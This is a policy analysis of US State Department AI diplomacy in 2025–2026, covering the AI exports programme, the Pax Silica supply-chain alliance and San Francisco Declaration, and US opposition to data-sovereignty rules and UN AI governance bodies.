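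For now, promoting AI exports probably takes more time from State's other economic work than from arms control. State recruits its diplomats into separate career tracks, and the officer who would raise military AI with a foreign ministry usually belongs to the political track. An economic officer busy with AI deals is more likely to neglect a report on the host country's debt than work on arms control. Exports and arms control compete more directly for time in small embassies, where one officer may cover both economic and political matters, and in the offices of senior officials such as the ambassador.

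### The $515 billion figure

Orr told the July hearing that State had contributed to more than $515 billion in commercial gains for American companies since 20 January 2025, supporting an estimated 1.4 million American jobs. Commerce reported $428 billion in deals for 2025. Neither figure is specific to AI. Commerce's September 2025 announcements, for instance, include a Boeing sale to Turkish Airlines.

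Commerce describes its deals as "client-verified", meaning that the companies it helped confirmed them. This makes it harder for officials to invent deals, but a company has little reason to tell Commerce that the help was useless, especially if it might want help again. State's claim to have contributed to a gain is even less precise. The jobs figure equals about one job per $368,000, and State probably calculated it by applying a standard ratio to the total, since counting jobs individually would be nearly impossible.

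Adding the two totals together would count some deals twice, because an ambassador and a commercial officer often work on the same deal. More importantly, neither total shows what difference the government made. If an airline had already decided to buy $10 billion worth of American aircraft and the ambassador then sent its chairman a letter of support, State could count the whole $10 billion, even though the letter changed nothing. The totals also leave out the hours diplomats spent on the deals, so they can't show whether export work is taking time from other work.

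Comparable figures for arms control don't seem to be public. Almost all of DiNanno's budget is foreign assistance, and the small remainder has to cover counterterrorism and arms sales as well as negotiations. State doesn't appear to publish a count of the people who work on arms control, let alone on military AI. In June 2026 Gregory Meeks, a Democratic congressman, said State had fired 1,300 career professionals with expertise in areas including energy, counterterrorism and nuclear nonproliferation, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). But Meeks also said more than 100 ambassadors' posts were vacant, which must hurt export promotion too. If the administration were moving people from arms control to sales, it would presumably fill those posts, since ambassadors can lobby for American companies.

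The lack of a comparable figure could still put arms control at a disadvantage. If talks prevent two drones from colliding, no client can verify that the talks prevented it. An official dividing a shrinking budget would see a figure of $515 billion for commercial diplomacy and none for arms control, and might be swayed even though the $515 billion figure is weak.

### Would companies make these sales anyway?

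In June 2026, while Commerce was still accepting applications, Sam Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil warned in Just Security that the programme might support sales that companies would have made anyway. They also objected that Commerce had not chosen target markets and that its criteria were vague. This leaves the choice of markets largely to the companies, which will prefer countries where they already expect to sell. Winter-Levy and Tawil want the government to treat the programme as economic statecraft, supporting only sales that serve a strategic purpose and would not happen without its help.

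Other critics have made similar points. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, notes that AI companies' global distribution already seems to work well. It warns that companies could take advantage of the government's efforts, or that the government could claim their deals as political victories. *An AI Exports Program Without a Map*, from the newsletter consensusdrift, adds that the programme could drift towards deals that officials and well-connected companies want, whether or not those deals serve a strategy.

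In December, before Commerce wrote the rules, CNAS (2025) had proposed a more specific remedy, which was to concentrate scarce resources on "swing markets", countries where private companies may invest too little given the country's strategic importance and economic potential. IFP's *America's AI Exports Program* gives a practical reason to be selective, since the government doesn't have enough diplomats or technical experts to negotiate in every market. But choosing swing markets would probably increase State's share of the work, because the Foreign Commercial Service is likely to have few or no staff in many of them. A better-targeted programme could therefore take more staff time from State's other duties than a wasteful one that helps Microsoft sell to countries where it already has an office.

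The administration justifies the programme mainly as a way to compete with China. Fogel called AI exports "a race America has to win". William Kimmitt, the under secretary who runs the International Trade Administration, argues that the programme will help ensure that other countries build their AI infrastructure on American technology, standards and values (International Trade Administration). On this view, a sale matters even if it earns little, because a country that builds its hospitals and ministries around one supplier's system will find it expensive to switch. *Washington Working to Expand AI Globally*, an American Enterprise Institute article (Tews, 2025), makes a related argument for acting early, while countries are still settling the rules and supply chains for AI.

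This is a good reason to compete for contested markets, but it doesn't answer the objection about sales that would have happened anyway. Commerce's preference for markets where American help could change a buyer's choice comes closer to answering it. But that is only a preference, and Commerce set no limit on approvals that would force it to choose contested markets over safe ones.

The 78 applications show that companies value the program's benefits, but not that they need them, because a company would want free introductions and faster licences either way. Salesforce, for example, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. A small company that has never sold abroad would be a better test, and Fogel said that small and medium-sized businesses did apply. Congress has also directed the Commercial Service to focus on such businesses, according to the Congressional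 Research Service's *The U.S. and Foreign Commercial Service*.

For large companies, the most valuable benefit may be priority review of their export licences. Three days after announcing the 33 packages, Commerce extended the licence requirement to more sales through its new chip rule. A consortium that gets its licence sooner has an advantage over other American suppliers, and perhaps over a Chinese supplier that can deliver at once. But in that case the programme is partly making up for a delay that the government created.

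## Pax Silica: an AI alliance built around supply chains

Commerce runs the export programme, but State created Pax Silica. Helberg launched it in Washington on 12 December 2025 as a coalition of governments that want to secure what AI depends on, including minerals, energy, chip factories, shipping and data centres. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, calls it the department's flagship initiative on AI and supply chains. The Carnegie Endowment sees it as the "front-end" of the effort to promote American technology abroad, partly to contain China's. Pax Silica is therefore a good guide to what State negotiates about AI when it can choose the subject.

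### What the founding declaration promises

The founding text is short, and the Australian Department of Industry reproduces it in full in *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The signatories "affirm", "recognize" and "believe" various points, and they describe their planned actions with the phrases "encourage efforts", "will endeavor" and "intend". The declaration contains no deadlines, budget, inspections or procedure for settling disputes. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, calls it a non-binding statement of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policy.

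The more concrete passages are about trade and security. Signatories will try to give trusted partners access to "the full stack" of AI technology, a phrase that Trump's export order had used in July. They intend to cooperate on investment security, which usually means screening foreign buyers of sensitive companies, and on enforcing their own rules against "undue access, influence, or control" over technology and infrastructure. They also object to dumping, the sale of goods abroad at unfairly low prices. China is the obvious target, although it is never named.

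The declaration has only half a sentence on AI safety, in which the signatories recognise that "trustworthy systems are essential to safeguarding our mutual security and prosperity". They don't define "trustworthy" or promise to test anything. Elsewhere, the related word "trusted" describes partners, networks, and developers and vendors, so it seems to be mainly about who supplies a system and much less about how the system behaves. The declaration doesn't mention military use. It mentions the most capable AI models, which it calls "frontier foundation models", only in a list of technologies on which the signatories hope to work together, and it sets no limit on how capable those models may become.

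Neither Pax Silica nor the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI is legally binding, but they differ in whose conduct they address. The Political Declaration covers its endorsers' own military systems, while Pax Silica's signatories mostly agreed to help each other and to guard against outsiders.

### From seven signatories to 24

The official list published with the declaration shows that seven countries signed on 12 December: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some reports differ. BowerGroupAsia's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies* reports that Israel attended the launch but did not sign. Elcano counts the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) among the founders, and the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* gives a total of eleven.

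Qatar became the eighth member on 12 January 2026. The UAE joined later that month, and India joined in February. Sweden joined on 17 March, when its foreign minister signed in Houston, according to the Government of Sweden's *Sweden joins Pax Silica initiative* (2026). Finland and the Philippines had also joined by early May, when the Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* listed 14 members, including Norway. The Lowy Institute's *Australia brings more than a quarry to Pax Silica* listed 15 because it included Greece.

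Pax Silica's membership grew most at a summit in Washington in late June. Helberg put the total at 24 in IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026). Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) gave a total of 22 and listed nine newcomers: the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands, Greece, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama. But the State Department's list had ten new countries that week, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), and adding ten to Norway's 14 gives Helberg's figure. The total had reached 25 by August, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026).

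The State Department says it chooses members for their alignment with American priorities and for what they can contribute. Japan and South Korea make semiconductors, Australia has minerals, and Qatar and the UAE have energy and money to invest. Norway has critical minerals and the world's largest sovereign wealth fund. Helberg was especially pleased that Israel and Qatar signed the same document, given how hostile they are to each other. That is a diplomatic achievement, though the document asks so little of its signatories that both probably found it easier to accept than a security agreement.

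Pax Silica's low demands may also explain why the European Union signed. At a January event, published as Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), Helberg complained that the EU's AI law practically guaranteed the bloc would have no AI industry. He called disagreement over AI and software the biggest obstacle to working with Brussels, but saw common ground on supply chains. Five months later, the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced that the Commission had signed for the EU. Signing didn't require the EU to change its AI law. The argument over AI regulation moved to a separate statement on AI opportunity, which 35 countries signed the same week.

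### Helberg's case for the alliance

Helberg told the Hudson audience that winning the AI race means winning in innovation, market share and supply chains. If chips or minerals run short, American companies build fewer data centres and eventually fall behind on AI. Chip designers often don't know where their manufacturers' minerals come from, and Helberg said many had started to look only after China restricted exports.

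Private companies would run Pax Silica's projects, and governments would remove obstacles for them. In Helberg's account, governments can also help by agreeing on what they need to protect. He didn't want to integrate American supply chains with a partner's and then find that a foreign military had bought the partner's biggest port. Pax Silica also gives members a place to discuss dumping, which can bankrupt a new refinery before it becomes competitive. Helberg roughly estimated in January that members accounted for 76 per cent of the world's semiconductor manufacturing capacity.

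The case for market share is closer to ordinary export promotion. "We want everyone on the American stack", Helberg said, comparing the contest to one between app stores, where the store with the most apps has the advantage. He acknowledged that whenever a country exports its technology, more people have it and the exporter loses some of its lead. State's approach is to export widely while adding safeguards against leaks to "entities of concern". For partners that had done business with China, Helberg promised strict standards and a policy of "trust but verify", a phrase Ronald Reagan made famous in nuclear talks with the Soviet Union. State would apply it to customers and suppliers, verifying that they aren't passing technology on.

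The sale of chips to China is the hardest part of this case to reconcile with the rest. In December 2025 the administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200, an advanced AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. Until then the best Nvidia chip that China could legally buy was the H20, a restricted version of an older design. Helberg defended the decision a few days after launching Pax Silica, in a briefing covered by Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*. He said that winning required "the best innovation and the most diffusion", and that although wider distribution creates more competition, the administration had "struck the right balance". He added that State takes part in reviewing every licence for advanced chips, including the H200.

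In Elcano's fuller version of the argument, the United States sells China a chip once a better one is on the way, and the revenue helps pay for the next generation, so China keeps buying but stays behind. Elcano estimates that Washington now aims for a gap of six to 18 months, compared with four or five years early in the Biden administration. Even an 18-month lead is of little help if the older chip is good enough for a weapon. Elcano expected the first H200s to go to military uses, because the data centres that Chinese companies rented abroad were unsuitable for sensitive work. That was a forecast, but an arms-control official reviewing the licence would have had good reason to raise it.

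Elcano is also sceptical about the motive, and describes the decision as a concession to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rather than to Xi. If that is right, the US loosened an export control for commercial reasons in the same month that State asked allies to tighten theirs. That would be evidence of promotion weakening restraint, although the control was unilateral and not part of an agreement. Helberg's defence doesn't settle the question, since an official would have said the same thing whether he believed in diffusion or was helping Nvidia.

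### Three projects and the money behind them

Not all spending on Pax Silica's projects has been confirmed. Normally, the State Department announces a foreign aid plan, Congress appropriates the money, the department obligates it by signing a grant or contract, and then the department pays it out. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) examined two of the projects but could not confirm that either had reached the contract stage by mid-November.

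The Pax Silica Fund is the largest. On 26 March 2026 State announced that it intended to allocate $250 million in foreign assistance to critical minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor infrastructure, and would work with Congress on the funding. The records Bureaucracy Times examined did not show how much of this Congress had appropriated or State had obligated or paid. A Senate committee has since asked State for a strategy covering Pax Silica, in a document accompanying its 2027 spending bill, but the request provides no funding and isn't yet law.

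Even if State spends all $250 million, the money won't buy much of a semiconductor supply chain. Germany offered Intel more than €10 billion for one manufacturing project that never went ahead. State hopes private investors and sovereign wealth funds will put in far more, and at least three members have made commitments through their funds, according to the Atlantic Council.

In Panama, the State Department wants to build a platform that verifies cargo. It would attach cryptographic proof of origin to shipments of chips, minerals and related goods, use AI to estimate which cargo is risky, and speed qualifying shipments through customs. Helberg chose Panama after a visit in May because its government was interested, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). About 3 per cent of the world's maritime trade goes through the Panama Canal.

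The funding became less certain as details emerged. In June Helberg described "PAX Pass" as a $50 million aid package for Panama. When State opened a competition for the work on 12 August, it said only that it "seeks to commit up to $50 million", again working with Congress. It later told applicants that this sum would cover both the pilot in Panama and a possible expansion to other countries. The public listing gave total programme funding as $0, which may be a clerical matter. Applications closed after eight days, on 20 August, and as of 17 November Bureaucracy Times had been unable to verify an award.

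The third project is an industrial zone at New Clark City, about two hours from Manila. The Philippines provided the land to State for two years, according to Banjo (2026), in *US to announce Norway's inclusion in Pax Silica group*. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, compares the site to 3,000 football fields, or almost 4,000 acres. Banjo gives its size as 4,000 square feet, probably a slip for acres. The visible public contribution so far is the Philippine land. State doesn't seem to have announced or spent any separate American money for the zone.

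The zone has drawn the most determined opposition to Pax Silica. More than 70 organisations have formed the Network Opposed to Pax Silica, and tens of thousands of people have joined protests. Farmers, students and activists fear that the project will strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. The Philippine government estimates that the zone could use up to 90 million litres of water a day. The protests suggest that the alliance's work will become much harder once it moves from declarations to construction. American diplomats in Manila will have to answer these complaints, which could take up the embassy's time.

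Helberg also announced smaller ventures at the June summit. The State Department and Stanford University will develop an advanced manufacturing curriculum called Foundry School, and Kazakhstan is to get its own economic security zone, intended to protect mineral supplies. None of the projects involves testing AI models or monitoring how people use them.

### The August letter to partners

In August 2026, the State Department prepared a letter to tell the 35 signatories of the statement on AI opportunity that they had to choose between the American coalition and a competing framework led by Beijing, according to ChinaTechNews (2026), a trade news site. The aim was to limit China's access to resources for developing AI with military and economic uses.

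This was a much harder line than Helberg had taken in January. Asked at Hudson about mineral-rich countries that were also on good terms with China, he said such ties would probably not keep them out, because "you have to meet people where they are". He argued that applying a "purity test" to everyone's past dealings would leave the United States short of friends. When Pax Silica launched, he had also presented it as a way to strengthen its members, not to punish China.

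It is unclear whether State sent the letter, and no government appears to have publicly switched sides because of it. Judging by State's account, the next Pax Silica document did not require signatories to renounce cooperation with Beijing. State may have softened the demand, or the letter may have remained a draft.

If partners did receive it, they could easily reply that the United States had approved chip sales to China eight months earlier, and that Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen in November, with AI and technology trade among the issues between them. A minister in Chile could reasonably ask why Chile had to choose between the two countries when Nvidia could sell to both. Export promotion might damage American credibility in this way, although no minister is known to have made this argument. A fair answer is that a country can trade with a rival and still object when its allies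 join the rival's institutions, as the United States did with the Soviet Union for decades.

### The San Francisco Declaration and its working groups

Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity on 15 November 2026, at a retreat Helberg convened. They were the seven founders plus Qatar, the UAE and India. Maxwell reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to follow within days. Most of the members that joined after the founders were not among the first signatories.

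State's press release, quoted in the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), said the new text gave the members "a common baseline" and a way to put it into practice. The baseline consists of two definitions that Helberg had been asking for since January. Sensitive technologies include the goods, software, materials and know-how that AI supply chains need, especially those that could give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

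The signatories also called for stronger enforcement of their national policies for protecting both. The declaration is the closest thing so far to the global alliance on technology controls that the AI Action Plan told State to design, but it is still a political commitment. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that it creates no automatic tariffs, trade bans or treaty-like obligations, and that any specific measures depend on later decisions by the participants.

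This time, the definition of sensitive technologies covers military matters, with a focus on what an adversary's forces might gain. State's account of the declaration includes no rule for the signatories' own armed forces and no limit on how capable anyone's models can be.

The declaration proposes five working groups, on the following subjects:

- "pro-innovation" policy frameworks
- adoption of AI across important economic sectors
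- supply-chain cooperation across the layers of AI technology
- safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience, officially "SI security and resilience".

The name of the group on policy frameworks echoes the wording of Executive Order 14320. The adoption group could help governments put AI into hospitals and factories, which would presumably enlarge the market for American suppliers. State hasn't said much about what "safe harbours" means, but the security hubs sound like the zones in the Philippines and Kazakhstan.

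An AI safety advocate who wanted to work through Pax Silica would probably approach its group on security and resilience. Members could discuss how to prevent the theft of a powerful model's weights, which worries both safety researchers and supply-chain officials. They could also compare methods for testing whether a model helps attackers break into a port's computers. But the harms the declaration describes are disruption, hostile control and the exposure of data, which might all be done to a system from outside. A model that behaves dangerously without an adversary's help doesn't fit that list very well. Someone would have to argue for including it, and the same governments also belong to another group that exists to keep regulation light.

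Helberg told IANS in June that "there's no ceiling to technology", and IANS summarised the administration's position as treating AI as a source of economic opportunity, not as something to constrain. Helberg was talking about productivity rather than safety, but an official with that outlook is unlikely to propose limits on AI.

### What the Atlantic Council thinks is missing

Some of Pax Silica's critics want more from it, though not necessarily more restraint. Lowy called the launch "clear on purpose yet vague on implementation". The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, credited the alliance with choosing members by capability and covering every layer of AI technology in one initiative. Earlier programmes had treated the same country as a close partner on minerals and a second-class one on chips. The Atlantic Council also set out three things the alliance would need to succeed.

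Pax Silica should help countries that mine minerals to refine them at home. Its members still depend on outsiders for raw materials, and a country that only exports ore has little reason to prefer the United States to China. The Atlantic Council proposed a fund for local processing, and the State Department's $250 million could pay for this if the money arrives. Chile, Argentina and Kazakhstan, which joined in June, also have minerals to process.

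The alliance is also short of skilled workers, including engineers who can work in chip factories' clean rooms and operators for power plants. The Atlantic Council recommended an agreement that would let these workers move between member countries, with shared training and mutual recognition of qualifications. The Foundry School addresses the training. Letting more foreign engineers into the United States would be a different sort of proposal for this administration, and the State Department couldn't authorize it alone.

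The Atlantic Council's third condition, common standards, is the closest to AI safety. Its reasoning is commercial, because an American product may need changes before it can be sold in a market with different rules. If members agreed on rules, Pax Silica could become "a de facto global AI regulatory zone". A company could then test a model once and sell it in some two dozen countries, which would give exporters a strong reason to support safety testing. However, exporters would gain much the same convenience if the members agreed on very weak rules. The Atlantic Council calls for governance as strong as the supply chains, but the working group's title suggests lighter governance.

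### Why excluding a rival is different from arms control

Pax Silica involves some restraint diplomacy, in that it limits the spread of technology and State negotiates those limits with other governments. But unlike arms control, it doesn't need the consent of the country it restricts. If the Netherlands, Japan and the United States all refuse to sell China a machine for making advanced chips, the refusal works whether or not China agrees, so the three governments can expect China to object and don't need to answer its objections.

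If the United States wanted to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a single AI model, it would need China's agreement and a way to check Chinese data centres. Without that agreement, Chinese companies could exceed the cap and overtake American companies that had to stop at it, and the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration could respond only by withholding more parts. China would also want to check American data centres. Each country would have to give up models it could otherwise have built, which Pax Silica has not asked of any member.

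Exclusion can even make such a bargain less likely. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a short commentary by Zhang Mengran and Zhong Jianli in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories "an exclusive small circle" that was politicising and blockading the supply chain. It argued that AI governance concerns all humanity and that a few countries can't define it. The commentary is partly propaganda, and it asks for access to technology, not limits on it. But Chinese officials who believe that Washington wants to keep China permanently behind will suspect that any American proposal for a cap has the same purpose.

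There is a reasonable case that the alliance could help arms control. Governments rarely accept limits without pressure, and countries that make most of the world's semiconductors could apply a great deal. They could offer China better access to chips in return for inspections, and cut off supplies if it cheated. This would work only if the members wanted the agreement, were willing to accept limits themselves, and acted before China could make enough good chips of its own. Elcano thinks China will lead in important parts of the industry within a few years.

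A platform that records where advanced chips came from and which port they passed through might also help inspectors estimate how much computing power a country has. It would not show what the chips were doing in a data centre, and it would cover only participating countries' trade. State designed the Panama pilot to move partners' cargo faster, so inspectors would need access to its records, which the companies shipping the chips may prefer to keep private.

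## The campaign against digital sovereignty and UN oversight of AI

Under Executive Order 14320, the State Department must analyse foreign rules that might make American AI less competitive. Rubio has gone further by ordering embassies to lobby against such rules. A memo he sent in November 2026 was at least his fourth directive of this kind in a year, according to The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (2026). The earlier ones dealt with the EU's Digital Services Act, with laws on where companies must store data, and with rumours that Washington has a "kill switch" for American technology abroad.

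Most of these directives oppose some form of digital sovereignty, meaning a state's effort to control the data, computing and AI that its economy depends on. It is unclear how many Rubio would have sent without the order, since American diplomats were already promoting the free flow of data under Biden, though more gently.

### The February cable on data laws

A cable Rubio signed on 18 February 2026 told diplomats to track foreign proposals to restrict the movement of data across borders and to "counter unnecessarily burdensome regulations, such as data localization mandates", which require companies to keep data from a country's residents on servers inside that country. Rubio argued that such laws raise costs, weaken cybersecurity, limit AI and cloud services, and make censorship easier, according to a Reuters report in CP24's *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives*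 (2026). He also accused China of bundling attractive infrastructure projects with restrictive data policies that give it access to other countries' information.

As an alternative, diplomats were to promote the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum, which the United States, Japan, Canada and others set up in 2022. Companies that join its voluntary scheme get a certificate showing that they meet common privacy standards. A government that relied on the scheme would care less about where a bank's records were stored and more about whether the company holding them had a certificate.

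The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, considers the warning about censorship legitimate because many governments use digital sovereignty to entrench surveillance and suppress dissent. But it points out that the United States has no comprehensive privacy law and that American companies profit from unrestricted data flows. Bert Hubert, a Dutch cloud expert who used to help regulate his country's intelligence services, told Reuters that the previous administration had tried to woo European customers, while this one was demanding that they disregard their own privacy rules.

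Two days after the cable, Kratsios led the American delegation at an AI summit in New Delhi and offered foreign governments "real AI sovereignty". The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes this as owning and using the best technology available, which would usually be American. Countries that bought it could also "keep sensitive data within their borders". The administration was advertising local storage in the same week it told diplomats to oppose laws requiring it. The two positions are compatible if local storage is voluntary, but a health minister who wants every hospital to store its data locally will probably need a law.

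### Helberg's argument about duplication

*The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (Helberg, 2026), published on 23 June, is the fullest version of the American argument. Diplomats can use its arguments, although it is not an instruction to them. Helberg objects to the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact and to the idea in the Secretary-General's reports that every country needs an "irreducible minimum" of AI. He takes this to mean that each country should have its own computers, data and models, partly paid for by a proposed multibillion-dollar fund.

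Helberg imagines forty governments that each pledge to build a national cloud and a national AI model. Each spends billions on a company that duplicates the other thirty-nine, in a market too small to support even one. By the time they finish, the leading American companies have moved on to something better. He wants governments to pursue "innovation sovereignty" instead, the ability to create something new. They would get existing technology from partners through Pax Silica and keep what their own companies learn by using it. He told the Financial Times that the coalition would help shape an alternative to the compact, according to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026).

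This is a strong argument against a small country training its own frontier model. The model would cost a great deal, probably perform worse than one the country could rent, and be out of date within a year or so. Helberg is less convincing about duplication as insurance. A hospital's backup generator duplicates the grid, and nobody considers it a waste of money. A modest national data centre that could keep the tax office running during a dispute with a supplier might be worth having even if it led to no innovation.

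Helberg's main example also supports the case for digital sovereignty. The United States had no company that made the core equipment for 5G mobile networks, so American companies bought it from allies and concentrated on software and cloud services. This worked because the allies were trustworthy. Washington kept out the Chinese supplier Huawei, partly to avoid depending on a company that Beijing could pressure. Europeans who worry about American cloud services are applying the same test to American companies. Helberg's prediction that American firms will keep "the fat margins, the soaring valuations, the commanding heights of the global economy" may also put off potential customers.

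### What 35 governments signed in June

The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* came two days after the essay, at the Pax Silica summit in Washington. The version published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs is about a page long. The signatories support policies that "advance technological innovation and promote investment" and aim to champion a "pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can test, deploy and expand "secure and trusted AI ecosystems".

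The words "risk", "safety" and "harm" do not appear. The signatories describe partnerships, semiconductors, connectivity and AI models as "trusted" but never define the term. They do not commit to any testing of models, although they want companies to be free to test their products.

In return for lighter regulation, the statement offers cooperation on energy, minerals, chips and data centres, and easier flows of venture capital. The signatories will also "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack". This could appeal to a country like South Korea, which makes memory chips and would rather help sell the technology than buy it.

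MLex summarised the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, but the wording is softer. It never mentions strict regulation or calls for the repeal of any law. It omits the UN, data localisation and digital sovereignty, all of which Helberg had attacked or Rubio had told diplomats to oppose. A signatory could require safety tests for medical AI and argue that they promote investment, because hospitals are more willing to buy products they trust. State got 35 signatures partly because it asked for so little, as it had with the Pax Silica declaration.

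The EU did loosen its rules that summer. It delayed its AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months but let the transparency rules take effect on 2 August (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). American pressure may have contributed, but European companies had been asking for a delay too.

### The CLOUD Act memo and European dependence

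The CLOUD Act is a 2018 American law that lets US authorities demand electronic records from companies under US jurisdiction, even when the records are stored abroad. In a memo of 23 November, Rubio told diplomats to defend the law to foreign officials by 19 December.

They were to challenge policies that could shut American companies out of government contracts, as International Business Times' *The U.S.'s Reach Into Foreign Data is Facing Pushback* (2026) reports. Rubio cited debates in Malaysia and named two European policies. One is SecNumCloud, a French certification for cloud services that includes safeguards against legal demands from outside the EU. The other is the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission proposed on 3 June. It would set EU-wide criteria for sovereignty and help public authorities reduce their dependence on non-European cloud companies, according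 to EconoTimes (2026).

Rubio gave embassies three arguments. The first is that American law has safeguards, including Justice Department oversight and judicial review. The second is that many other countries have similar powers. The third is that the CLOUD Act is unlike China's data laws, under which companies have to hand over data without due process or a right of appeal. Unlike the February cable, the memo doesn't seem to give diplomats an alternative arrangement to offer, only reassurance.

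The second argument is better than Europeans might like to admit. Under the EU's own e-evidence regulation, which began to apply in August 2026, a prosecutor in one member state can order a company that offers services in the EU to produce data stored anywhere. The European proposals are also partly protectionist. A government could keep files away from American investigators by encrypting them and keeping the keys, whereas preferring European suppliers also helps European companies win business. However, encryption is less practical for AI services, which usually have to read the data to work on it.

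The European reply is mainly about dependence. A French ministry may accept that American courts are fair and still not want them to decide who reads its files. A company can ask an American judge to cancel an order that would break the law of a qualifying foreign government, and the judge weighs both governments' interests. But the Justice Department belongs to an administration that has threatened allies with tariffs, sanctions and the seizure of territory. Europeans also fear that Washington could cut off a service altogether, which encryption wouldn't prevent. In July, Rubio had told diplomats to counter that idea, according to *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to play down fears* (Stanciuc, 2026).

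The State Department has a stronger case against a rule that excludes American companies entirely than against one that covers only defence files or health records. A progress report from the EU's member governments says the proposed act should leave most of the market open to like-minded partners. The EU doesn't expect to adopt it until late 2027, so American diplomats have time to argue for a narrow version. But Rubio's stated concern was that such rules would "block US companies from significant and growing market opportunities", which gives European officials reason to doubt that Washington is mainly worried about privacy.

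### The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for civilian AI on 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who review existing research and publish an annual report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting at which governments, companies and others discuss subjects such as safety and poorer countries' access to AI. The United States let the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), pass without a vote.

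The United States made its opposition explicit a month later, when Kratsios told a UN debate that it rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). He repeated the point in New Delhi in February 2026, saying "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

On 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's 40 members. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* quotes the American representative as speaking "with sovereignty in mind" and calling the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact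 of artificial intelligence* (2026) identifies her as Lauren Lovelace, a counselor at the US Mission. Within a week, the United States both objected to a UN panel on grounds of sovereignty and told its embassies to fight other countries' data sovereignty.

Lovelace urged the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" new technologies. The US government had already called UN efforts to control AI "counterproductive" in a 2025 statement to the UN's disarmament committee, so the mention of peace and security was probably not an invitation to take up military AI.

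The panel can't regulate anything. Its first report, published in July, found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months while reliable methods of controlling them lagged behind. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies, because they thought that would politicise the evidence. A better American objection is that scientific panels often lead to rules. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, and governments signed a climate treaty two years later. Washington could also point to Ukraine, which abstained in February and complained that the expert nominated by Russia helped run a state-owned bank.

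America's partners mostly didn't share its objections. Australia, Israel, Norway and South Korea joined an EU statement welcoming the panel, and the United Kingdom supported it as well. All five countries have joined Pax Silica, the State Department's coalition, so membership has evidently not required governments to stop supporting the UN's work on AI.

The United States did attend the dialogue's first session in Geneva in July, at working level. Tanner and colleagues report that Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, talked about adoption, economic growth and deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty. The EU's speaker warned of a race to the bottom. In consultations before the meeting, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The dialogue might therefore disappoint AI safety advocates who want binding limits, even if Washington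 supported it.

### Market barriers and safety rules

Some of the measures that the United States has opposed mainly affect who can sell, others mainly aim to reduce harm, and several do both.

| Measure | Effect on American sellers | Harm it is meant to reduce | American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data localisation | Higher costs for foreign cloud companies | Foreign access to personal data, though some governments want it for surveillance | February cable |
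| Network fees, which telecoms companies would charge large online services for traffic | A direct cost | None from AI | Trade talks; the EU promised in August 2025 not to adopt them |
| SecNumCloud and the proposed EU cloud law | Fewer public contracts | Foreign legal demands and loss of service | November memo |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law | Limits on transfers, and large fines | Misuse of personal data | February cable |
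| Digital Services Act | Duties and fines for large platforms | Illegal content online | 2025 order to build opposition |
| EU AI Act | Compliance costs | Harm from AI in areas such as hiring | Public criticism |
| UN scientific panel | None directly | Ignorance of AI's risks | Vote against its members |

The GDPR is the clearest example of a rule that both limits what a company may do with a patient's records, including using them to train a model, and restricts sending them abroad. A diplomat who cared only about market access could object only to the limits on transfers. Rubio's cable criticised both the "data processing restrictions" and the "cross-border data flow requirements", so his complaint included the rules that protect patients from companies in their own country.

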